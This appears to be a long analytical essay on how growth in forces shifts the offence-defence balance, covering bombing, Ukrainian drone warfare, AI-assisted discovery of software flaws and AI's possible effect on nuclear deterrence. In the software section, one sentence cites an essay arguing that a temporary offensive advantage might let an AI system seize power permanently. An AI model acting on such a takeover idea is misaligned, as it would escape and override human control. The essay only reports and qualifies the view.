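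Choosing the ratio between the fleets was difficult in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Its planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be about 50% larger than the defender's. At 70%, the American fleet would have been 43% larger than Japan's, short of that margin, but at 60% it was 67% larger. The treaty also left the number of cruisers unlimited, and the navies competed in building them until another agreement in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, and the battleship limits lapsed two years later.

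### How many soldiers fit on a front

Limited space can cause saturation even when two armies want to outnumber each other. The square law assumes that every soldier can shoot, which is impossible in a mountain pass with room for only 50 riflemen a side. If the forces of 100, 120 and 200 each meet the same 80 opponents there, and each side replaces its fallen riflemen from behind, all three forces lose about 55 soldiers, and the extra men in the largest force never get to shoot.

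The Western Front of the First World War resembled such a pass, several hundred kilometres long. Both armies had enough men to fill it from end to end, so neither could find an open flank, and concentrating more men for an attack often meant more casualties. The number of men needed to hold a line depends heavily on its length, so a defender needs a roughly fixed number. If both armies grow, the attacker may benefit at first by finding gaps, until the defender has enough troops to close them. Some theorists call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

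Weapons determine how many soldiers an army can usefully place on a stretch of front, and in Ukraine drones have made that number very small. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian drones systematically hunt Russian forces. Concentrated troops suffer rapid losses there, so Russian soldiers usually advance slowly in groups of two to five. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* finds that neither army has been able to mass infantry or heavy equipment near the front.

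Space does not limit firepower in the same way. Watling notes that an attacker who concentrates against one sector also comes under fire from the neighbouring ones. A drone operator several kilometres back does not take up a place in the firing line. Drones may therefore come closer than infantry ever did to meeting Lanchester's assumption that everyone can shoot.

### Did heavier bombing break German morale?

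British and American bombers dropped about 1.4 million tons of bombs on Germany, partly in the hope of breaking civilian morale. In June and July 1945, interviewers for the US government's Strategic Bombing Survey questioned 3,711 German civilians in 34 towns. The survey's report, *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), sorted the towns into four groups by the tonnage dropped on them.

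| Average tons of bombs per town | None | 500 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High morale | 59% | 51% | 42% | 44% |
| Willing to surrender | 51% | 54% | 59% | 59% |
| Believed leaders wanted what was best for them | 62% | 52% | 44% | 48% |

The first 500 tons of bombs lowered the share of people with high morale by eight percentage points. The next 5,500 tons lowered it by nine, and another 24,000 tons did not lower it further. The Survey concluded that lighter raids spread over more towns would have damaged morale more than heavy raids on a few.

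Tonnage does not account for a city's size, so the heavily bombed group might have contained bigger cities that could absorb more bombs. The Survey checked this by sorting the cities again by the share of homes destroyed. *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945*, a chapter on diminishing returns to strategic bombing, reports that 41% of people had low morale in undamaged cities, 56% where bombs had destroyed 1 to 19% of homes, and 53% where they had destroyed 60 to 80%. The share of people with low morale therefore levelled off on this measure too.

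Morale kept falling, however, as the harm to each person increased. The share of people with high morale was 59% among those who had escaped personal harm, 53% among those with damaged property, 43% among those whose sleep or health had suffered as well, and 35% among those who had been injured or had a casualty in the immediate family. The flattening across towns therefore doesn't show that individuals became indifferent to further losses. Many of the most demoralized people had left the heavily bombed cities, so they weren't interviewed there. The Survey also suspected that the heaviest raids made people apathetic and easier for the Nazi authorities to control. It found no support for the theory that bombing stiffened resistance by making people angry at the Allies.

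The occupying powers interviewed Germans after the defeat, so some had reason to exaggerate how willing they had been to surrender during the war. This should matter less for comparisons between towns, since people everywhere had the same incentive. The unbombed towns are an imperfect baseline, because news of the raids had reached them.

Low morale didn't produce a revolt, and depressed workers mostly kept working. Attacks on fuel plants did far more damage to the war effort, but there too, more bombing eventually added little. Bombers dropped about 12,200 tons on the plants in October 1944 and 32,500 in November, yet the loss of aviation fuel was only 9% greater in November because there was little production left to destroy.

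*The Age of the World Wars* argues that a curve of damage against bomb tonnage describes bombing only while everything else stays the same. In 1941, only 22% of the British pilots who claimed to have hit their target had come within five miles of it. Better navigation and fighter escorts then raised the damage from each ton, while German guns and fighters lowered it. These changes probably mattered more than the number of bombs, but they came too quickly for anyone to estimate the curve precisely.

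### Drones over Ukraine

Russia's long-range drone attacks on Ukraine repeat this contest at a much faster pace. The main weapon is the Shahed, a small flying bomb that costs about $35,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* found that the Shahed was the most cost-effective munition in Russia's long-range arsenal, even though fewer than 10% hit their targets.

More drones at first brought more than proportional results. According to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, Russia went from about 200 launches a week in September 2024 to over 1,000 in March 2025, often losing more than three-quarters of them. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) reports that monthly launches had risen from 1,900 to 5,300 and that the hit rate was close to 20%. If the earlier rate was below 10%, the number of launches nearly tripled while the number of hits grew more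 than fivefold. A defence that can stop only so many drones in one night explains this well, because every drone beyond that number gets through. (The "saturation" in the CSIS title means swamping a defence, which is the reverse of flattening returns.)

Russia then stopped increasing its drone launches for a while. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, about 2,000 of them decoys. They averaged 166 a day, below the July peak of 203. Limited factory capacity could explain this as easily as a judgment that more drones were not worth buying.

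Ukraine, meanwhile, reduced what Russia gained from each launch. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that the interception rate rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March. The share getting through fell by about half, so Russia needed about twice as many launches for the same result. At $35,000 a drone, the cost of each one that got through rose from about $177,000 to $350,000.

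The change came largely from cheap interceptor drones, which had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi 2026, *A war of drones*). Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, then launched fewer. It then turned to jet-powered models, which are harder to intercept, and launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. The gap between launches and interceptions widened again.

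By late October Ukraine was stopping more of the jets, though Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned that trouble with the satellite internet service threatened this progress. For one week in late November, Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, gives these official rates and press counts:

| | Stopped | Got past | Implied launches |
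|---|---|---|---|
| Jet drones | 77% | 255 | about 1,100 |
| Other drones | 91% | about 70 | about 800 |

A jet drone was about two and a half times as likely as an older drone to get past the defences. These figures come from Ukraine, and a drone that gets through may still miss its target. But Russia launched roughly 1,900 drones in a week, well above the average for October 2025, so it had evidently decided that more drones were worth having.

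The advantage in drones has also shifted between the two sides at the front. Watling found in 2025 that Russia had copied Ukraine's drone tactics and reduced their benefit to Ukraine. The analysis project Re: Russia later reported that Ukraine had regained the lead with drones that were much harder to jam, extending the zone in which it could hunt Russian forces to 50 or 60 kilometres.

In early December 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). At that rate, if Russia launched another thousand, about 200 would get through, and more if Ukraine ran short of interceptors. Russia therefore has a military reason to keep building them until Ukraine finds a better way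 to shoot them down.

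## Software vulnerabilities: when more spending on both sides favours the defender

If Russia doubled its attack drones and Ukraine doubled its interceptors, it is not obvious which side would gain. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask this question about conflict in general in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They argue that growth on both sides, which helps the attacker first and the defender later on a crowded front, can have the same effect in other kinds of conflict. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

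The ratio of attacking to defensive spending needed to win can change as both sides spend more. Earlier writers had often assumed it was fixed, so that if $3 million of attacking forces could just beat $1 million of defences, $6 million would just beat $2 million. But an attacker can walk around a half-built border wall, so the second half is worth much more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

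### Filling a front

Garfinkel and Dafoe's first model is of a ground invasion. The front has *N* points where the attacker could strike, and at most *M* units of troops can usefully fight at any one of them. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than *B* times as many troops there as the defender has. (A traditional rule of thumb puts *B* at 3.) The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its *D* units evenly. The attacker packs its troops into as few points as it can. At each point it strikes, until the defender's own troops there reach the limit *M*:

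troops breaking through = attackers at that point − *B* × *D*/*N*

If the result is negative, nobody gets through. The model also assumes that all points are alike, that no reinforcements arrive during the battle, and that each side's losses are proportional to the size of the enemy force. The figures below use 10 points, a limit of one unit per point, and *B* = 2.

| Units on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Units breaking through |
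|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two armies are the same size in every row. When both are small, the attacker has the advantage because it can concentrate where the defender is thin. Once the defender has half a unit everywhere, the attacker would need more than one unit at a single point to break through, and there isn't room for that many. The defender therefore never needs more than *NM*/*B*, or five units, however large the attacker's army becomes.

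The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the model fairly well. The Allies used deception to make the Germans guard many possible landing sites, and then had superior forces where they landed. If both sides' armies had been much larger, the Germans might have been able to hold every site they thought plausible.

AI can't produce more soldiers, but it could help armies fill a front with cheap robots, which should eventually help the defender. But robots might raise *M* by fighting in denser formations than people or, like the drones in Ukraine, from many kilometres away. The defender would then need more robots to close the front.

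### Finding the same flaws

The second model is about zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that its developers and users don't know about. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed:

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that no new flaws appear, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until the flaws run out. They also treat any flaw the defender finds as useless to the attacker, which in effect assumes that the defender fixes it promptly.

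A simplified illustration shows the pattern. Suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability *x*, so the chance that a flaw is usable is *x*(1 − *x*). Out of 100 flaws:

| *x* | Found by the attacker | Of those, missed by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 |

As *x* rises, the defender's marginal return overtakes the attacker's. At *x* = 0.1, one more discovery by the attacker yields 0.9 of a usable flaw on average, while one more discovery by the defender removes only 0.1. At *x* = 0.9, these figures are reversed.

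Nine usable flaws may still be far too many if an attacker needs only one to get into a system. The defender then has to find about 99 of the 100 before the expected number of usable flaws falls below one. With 10,000 flaws, it has to find 99.99% of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better AI tools as growth in both *A* and *D*, since each side can find more flaws for the same money. All else being equal, that growth would help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. But they call the short-run effect ambiguous, because automated tools might be more likely than people to find the same flaws as each other, which would favour the defender. Nobody can say exactly where software is on this curve, because the number of undiscovered flaws is unknown.

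The curve also assumes that both sides are equally good at finding flaws. If the defender finds 50 of the 100 flaws and the attacker finds 10, the attacker can use five, but if those numbers are swapped, the attacker can use 45. Which side gets a better model first could matter more than how good both sides' models eventually become.

The middle of the curve could be dangerous even if the end is safe, and a defender has to get past *x* = 0.5 to reach *x* = 0.9. The essay *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that a temporary offensive advantage may be enough for an AI system to take power permanently. That essay is about conflict between humans and AI in general, though, and stolen data or a broken power grid is usually a recoverable loss.

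### Why missile defence is different

In both of these models, the defender can eventually cover every point of attack, and full coverage stops the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a missile defence could ever achieve such coverage, so they expect growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. If an attacker fires *A* missiles, the defender divides *D* interceptors evenly among them, and each interceptor has a chance *P* of hitting, then:

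missiles getting through = *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If two interceptors are fired at each missile and each has a 70% chance of stopping it (*P* = 0.7), 9% of missiles get through on average. That is 0.9 missiles when 20 interceptors face 10 missiles, and nine when 200 face 100, so the number of hits grows even though the share stays the same. A solid wall of interceptors would change this, but they would get in each other's way.

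Defensive drones have a better chance of filling the air around a target, because they can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think OD-scaling is plausible here but far from certain.

### A model in which the defender's advantage erodes

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, May 2026) presents a less encouraging model of cyber conflict. The defender invests *d* in AI and the attacker invests *a*. The attacker's investment makes attacks stronger and also weakens the defences already in place, because attackers adapt to whatever the defender has deployed. The weakening grows with *d*, since there is more defence to undermine.

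If attacks would succeed half the time with no AI on either side, a slightly simplified version of the formula is:

chance of a breach = *h* / (*h* + 1 + *δd*)

Here *h* is the strength of the attack, which starts at 1 and rises with *a*, and *δ* is the effectiveness of each unit of defence, which falls as *a* rises. Bono divides the effect of one more unit of attack by the effect of one more unit of defence, and calls the result the arms race ratio. When the ratio is below 1, one more unit of defence has a larger effect than one more unit of attack.

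Take an example with invented numbers, in which *h* = √(1 + *a*) and *δ* = 2/(1 + *a*/2). Before the attacker invests anything, the ratio works out at 0.25 + *d*. The defender starts with a fourfold advantage, which is gone by *d* = 0.75. It has still gained from investing, since the chance of a breach has fallen from 50% to 29%. But the attacker now has much more reason to invest. If both sides then grow together, the results are:

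| Investment by each side | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 67% |

This is the reverse of OD-scaling, because more spending on both sides helps the defender first and the attacker later. The models differ because Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender has a finite list of flaws to repair, and each stays repaired. Bono's defender relies on measures such as intrusion detection, which need continual work because attackers can learn to evade them.

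The table assumes that both sides keep increasing their investment, which they might not choose to do. Bono shows that, under certain conditions, two sides that weigh the benefit of investing against the cost settle at a single finite level, though it may be expensive. The fall in *δ* is also assumed rather than measured.

Defenders could use AI to attack their own systems first. Bono thinks this would help but not solve the problem, because defenders, unlike attackers, must fix each vulnerability they find without breaking anything their users depend on.

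Sharing warnings might do more good than spending more. In Bono's worst case, a defender with 100 separate systems has an arms race ratio 100 times as high as a defender with one. If a warning from any system is just as useful for protecting all the others, the number of systems makes no difference. Even if each warning is only a tenth as useful elsewhere, the ratio is only about nine times as high. But a company that shares warnings mostly benefits others, so Bono expects companies to spend too much on their own defences and too little on sharing.

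### Are the flaws running out?

Researchers and companies publish software flaws under a common numbering system called CVE. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 2026 total passed 100,000 by mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a count of 100,222 from the security firm VulnCheck and 97,664 from another tracker, which had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

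The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in Greig (2026), *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. New discoveries should become rarer as defenders get close to finding every flaw, so the rise suggests they are not close. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, the number of records has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. That could inflate the long-run trend but is unlikely to explain a doubling within eight months. Any one program probably has a finite number of flaws, but there is no sign that the world's software as a whole is running out of them.

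New code also adds flaws to the stock. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws a year to a system and defenders remove 40% of the flaws present each year. The stock settles at 50, since 40% of 50 is 20. If AI helps programmers write twice as much code at the same error rate, defenders have to remove 80% a year to keep the stock at 50. AI that checks code before release would reduce the number of flaws added.

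VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady share of published flaws, about 1.4%. The number of published flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too. Google, using a much narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because changes in the numbering system affect only the published count.

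Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is about flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't, and neither count measures these. The low share does suggest that attackers already know of many more flaws than they use.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone repairs them

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave industry and open-source partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in critical software. In terms of the formal model, this was an attempt to raise the defender's *x* before the attacker's. Anthropic also reports flaws directly to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of those flaws.

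By 2 November the ledger contained 37,966 findings. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also reports that the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes since early September.

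The true number of repairs is higher than the review's count. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the review with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched. The dashboard's figure includes repairs by maintainers who never answered the report. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be harsh about a rival source. Even by the dashboard's count, though, only about one in eight reported flaws has been patched.

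The simplified illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose the defender repairs only a share *r* of the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use a proportion *x*(1 − *rx*) of all flaws. Out of 100:

| Share of finds repaired | *x* = 0.1 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |
| 12% | 9.9 | 47 | 80 |

If defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find, the number of usable flaws never comes back down, so better discovery on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Glasswing's share of flaws repaired should rise as maintainers work through recent reports, but it would have to roughly quadruple to reach half.

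Delays begin before repair. Most of the 37,966 findings have not reached a maintainer, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service, which Anthropic began offering in October, that lets projects choose to receive reports no human has checked. This moves the checking to the maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

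Some of the backlog may therefore be harmless. Outside firms checked 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% valid, but a valid flaw can still be of little use to an attacker. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By VulnCheck's count, attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic.

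Repairs can be much faster when the software's owner has enough staff and a reason to act. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company fixed that many problems in its own systems. But an open-source project may depend on a few volunteers, who can't fix flaws any faster just because someone else has bought a better scanner.

Delay also becomes more dangerous if AI tools tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected such overlap to help the defender. If each side independently finds 10 flaws out of 100, they share one on average and the attacker has nine to itself. If similar tools lead them to share five, the attacker has five to itself. But this helps the defender only if it repairs the shared flaws before the attacker uses them. In Anthropic's ledger, findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to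 1,670 in November, so rediscovery is happening, though duplicates are only about 4% of the total.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before the company discloses a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, links the change, due in 2027, to the greater likelihood that others will rediscover the same flaws. A shorter deadline protects users if maintainers can meet it, but if they can't, attackers learn about flaws that nobody has fixed.

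Even when a patch exists, it protects only the users who install it. Google attributed the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to attackers quickly using flaws that were already public, not to a surge in new zero-days. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, and attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports attacks on VulnCheck's test copies of a medical records system within 24 hours of its flaws receiving CVE numbers. Publishing a flaw can therefore help attackers against users who are slow to update, even though Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw known to both sides as worthless to the attacker.

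For much open-source software, checking and repairing flaws and installing the fixes now limit the defender more than finding flaws does. Another AI system that only finds flaws would add little to these projects, while one that could write and test reliable repairs would be much more valuable. Until checking, repair and installation catch up, more investment in discovery on both sides is likely to favour the attacker, although the damage may be limited because attackers can use only some of the flaws they find.

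## Whether a lead in AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

McNamara's damage curve was based only on the warheads that reach their targets. A country with a large lead in AI might be able to stop nearly all of a rival's warheads, by destroying them before launch or intercepting them afterwards. The rival would then no longer be on the flat part of the curve, where additional warheads add little damage.

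Suppose a country with the Soviet Union's cities faces 1,600 one-megaton warheads. By the 1964 figures, stopping the first 1,200 would save only 6% of its industry, while stopping the last 100 would save 50%. The marginal return on disarming a rival therefore rises as the attacker comes closer to stopping every warhead. A small technical lead may be worth little against a large arsenal, but a very large lead could be worth a great deal.

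### What a disarming strike must achieve

An attacker that wants to escape retaliation has to do all of the following within minutes or hours:

1. Find and destroy the submarines at sea.
2. Find and destroy the mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry some of Russia's and China's missiles.
3. Destroy the silos, whose positions are known but which only a very close hit will break.
4. Disrupt warning and command, so that the victim can't fire before the first warheads land (a policy called launch on warning).
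5. Intercept whatever survives.

Success at one of these tasks does little if another fails. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to an interview the 80,000 Hours podcast published in March 2026. Suppose the victim has five submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one survives. If the attacker's chance per submarine rises to 99%, there is still a 5% chance that at least one survives.

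The tasks can partly substitute for each other, since good interceptors could stop a few missiles that the first strike missed. Surprise also helps the attacker, because in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. But a nervous government can send out more of both, which costs money and requires no new technology.

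### Pimpale's argument about costs

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, believes these tasks have always been possible in principle but far too expensive. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could change this by the mid-2030s.

He expects AI to automate most of the design, systems integration and paperwork in aerospace, cutting the leading country's costs about tenfold while its rival's costs stay the same. The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar and laser satellites would look for submarines, which underwater drones would then follow, and the radar satellites would also find mobile launchers. Submarine-launched missiles on low, flat trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving the victim little time to react, and AI-discovered software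 flaws could be used to confuse its warning systems. Interceptors in orbit would destroy any surviving missiles the victim launched. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the number of interceptors at about 100,000.

The laggard could respond by building more silos, submarines and launchers. This usually worked during the Cold War because adding a missile was cheaper than stopping one. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this cost-exchange ratio, so that each new silo would cost the laggard more than the leader would pay to defeat it. Building more weapons would then no longer protect the laggard.

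His own example relies on a hundredfold saving. He supposes that a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, then reverses the ratio by assuming that the interceptor's price falls to $100,000. A tenfold saving would only make the two costs equal, at $1 million each. At equal costs, a much richer leader might still win by outspending its rival, but it would have to match every dollar the laggard spent.

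Savings in research also probably wouldn't carry over to production. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48% of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22%, and the cost of producing what they sold 31 to 51%. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For total costs to fall tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80%.

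Pimpale replies that production costs include a lot of engineering, testing and quality control, and that the price of a bought component includes its maker's research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. This argument is strong when companies make equipment in small numbers, but weaker for 100,000 interceptors. If an interceptor cost $2 billion to design and $1 million to make, spreading the design cost over 100,000 of them would add only $20,000 to each.

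| Interceptors ordered | Average cost | Saving if design were free |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $21 million | 95% |
| 100,000 | $1.02 million | 2% |

A large order already spreads the design cost over many interceptors, and once the design exists, the cost-exchange ratio depends on the cost of making one more. AI could still help by designing an interceptor that is much cheaper to make, but how much cheaper depends on materials and factories, and can't be inferred from a company's research budget. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note a similar objection from sceptics, that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production.

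The assumption that the laggard's costs stay the same is just as important. In the longer essay, Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would have the same engineering tools long before the United States finished preparing. Pimpale expects the lead to grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and governments will guard their secrets more closely. That may happen, but his argument then depends on the size of the lead as well as on how much AI cuts costs. The argument is more convincing for Russia, which he expects to rely on freely available models several years behind the best.

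Orbital interceptors look more useful after a first strike than on their own. The American Physical Society panel estimated that stopping each modern missile would take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles fired together from the same area. That would fall far short against a full Russian launch, but it might be enough against a surviving submarine with 16 missiles. A rival would therefore have good reason to worry about such a defence even if it could never stop the rival's whole arsenal.

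### Lieber and Press on accuracy and tracking

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made a version of this argument long before current advances in AI. In 2006 they warned that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and they renewed the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. In 2017 they argued that improved accuracy was making hardened silos vulnerable, and that better sensors were doing the same to forces that rely on hiding.

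A warhead that lands twice as close to a silo needs only one-eighth of the yield to have the same chance of destroying it, because blast radius grows slowly with yield. If the typical miss falls from 100 metres to 10, a 0.3-kiloton warhead can replace a 300-kiloton one. Smaller warheads produce much less fallout, so Pimpale thinks a future strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He worries that this would weaken the nuclear taboo, leaders' deep reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

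Cold War history gives some support to the idea that submarines can be tracked. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often follow Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale also cites a secret 1983 American study, which found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The Soviet ability to retaliate may therefore have been less secure than most people believed.

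Even with good tracking and accurate missiles, a complete disarming strike would still be very difficult. If two warheads are aimed at each silo and each has a 90% chance of destroying it, 1% of the silos will survive. That would have left the Soviets with about 14 of their 1,398 silos, and some silos held missiles with ten warheads. Pimpale agrees with much of Lieber and Press's argument but thinks their 2006 paper made several optimistic assumptions. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear state, and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them.

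AI could also make weapons easier to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fear of perfect surveillance with RAND researcher Edward Geist's suggestion that AI may act as a "fog of war machine". An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives examples such as faked satellite images and underwater drones that imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine. Lieber and Press are probably right that silos have become more vulnerable, but their case is much weaker for weapons that their owners can move and surround with decoys.

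### How hard it is to find a submarine

Submarines are the hardest test for Pimpale's argument because seawater blocks radar and most other signals that sensors use in air. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, published in International Security, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that might make submarines easier to find. Only one, using AI to process passive sonar, offered a real improvement. Passive sonar listens for submarine noise, and AI can help pick out a faint pattern from the background. Sanchez judged the gain incremental and thought a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

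*Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez's earlier summary of the research, explains that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the main obstacles to detecting ballistic missile submarines, while satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything that looks plausible.

A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. A quantum sensor ten times as sensitive as today's magnetic sensors could therefore detect a submarine only about twice as far away.

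Lasers face a similar limit. Pimpale hopes that laser satellites could find submarines down to 200 metres, and CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* gives 200 metres as the present limit for such sensors, though some project 500. If the water is clear enough to let half the light through every 20 metres, about a thousandth of the light would survive a trip to 100 metres and back, but only a millionth would survive a trip to 200 metres and back. Less would survive in murkier water, and the lasers can't penetrate clouds.

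An evolutionary gain in sonar could still matter if drones became cheap. Suppose submarines can hide anywhere in 50 million square kilometres of ocean, and each drone can detect a submarine up to 10 kilometres away. Covering the whole area would take about 160,000 drones. If AI doubled that range, each drone would cover four times the area, and 40,000 would be enough. The cheaper engineering that Pimpale describes could also reduce the cost of each drone.

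Forty thousand drones would still have to stay at sea for months, send reports without becoming easy to find, and survive in waters near Russia and China, where those countries often keep their submarines. If each drone raised one false alarm a year, the attacker would have to investigate about 110 a day. It would also have to track every submarine continuously, because a day-old position is of little use.

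Others are more hopeful about detection. An article from City St George's, a university in London, describes how distributed acoustic sensing could turn the optical fibres in ordinary internet cables into long underwater microphones. Cheap uncrewed ships could carry more sensors across the oceans. These methods might work well near chokepoints or along a cable, but finding every submarine at the same moment is much harder. For known technologies, the physics supports Sanchez's view over Pimpale's, though Sanchez could be wrong about a technology that nobody has thought of yet.

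### Why deterrence would probably survive

In an 80,000 Hours interview, Carnegie Endowment fellow Sam Winter-Levy and former White House official Nikita Lalwani argue that a nuclear state could probably keep its deterrent even against a rival with better AI. They expect each new method of attack to prompt a countermeasure, often a cheap one.

Winter-Levy thinks AI could be very useful for finding mobile launchers, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. If AI narrowed the area where a launcher might be hiding, the attacker would need fewer warheads to destroy it. But the defender can cover roads with netting, drive the launchers faster and build decoy trucks. With three convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker has to find and hit four times as many vehicles.

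Decoys are a problem for Pimpale's cost argument. The laggard could respond to each new satellite with a truck carrying a plywood missile instead of with a new missile, and it may be able to afford these decoys even without help from AI.

Command systems are also hard to disable completely. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The American command system has more than 150 separate parts. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead.

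Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken these systems, perhaps by delaying a response while other weapons hit their targets. But an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Nor can anyone rehearse destroying all of another country's submarines and launchers at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's assessment of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. If the assessment were wrong, China could use its surviving weapons to destroy American cities.

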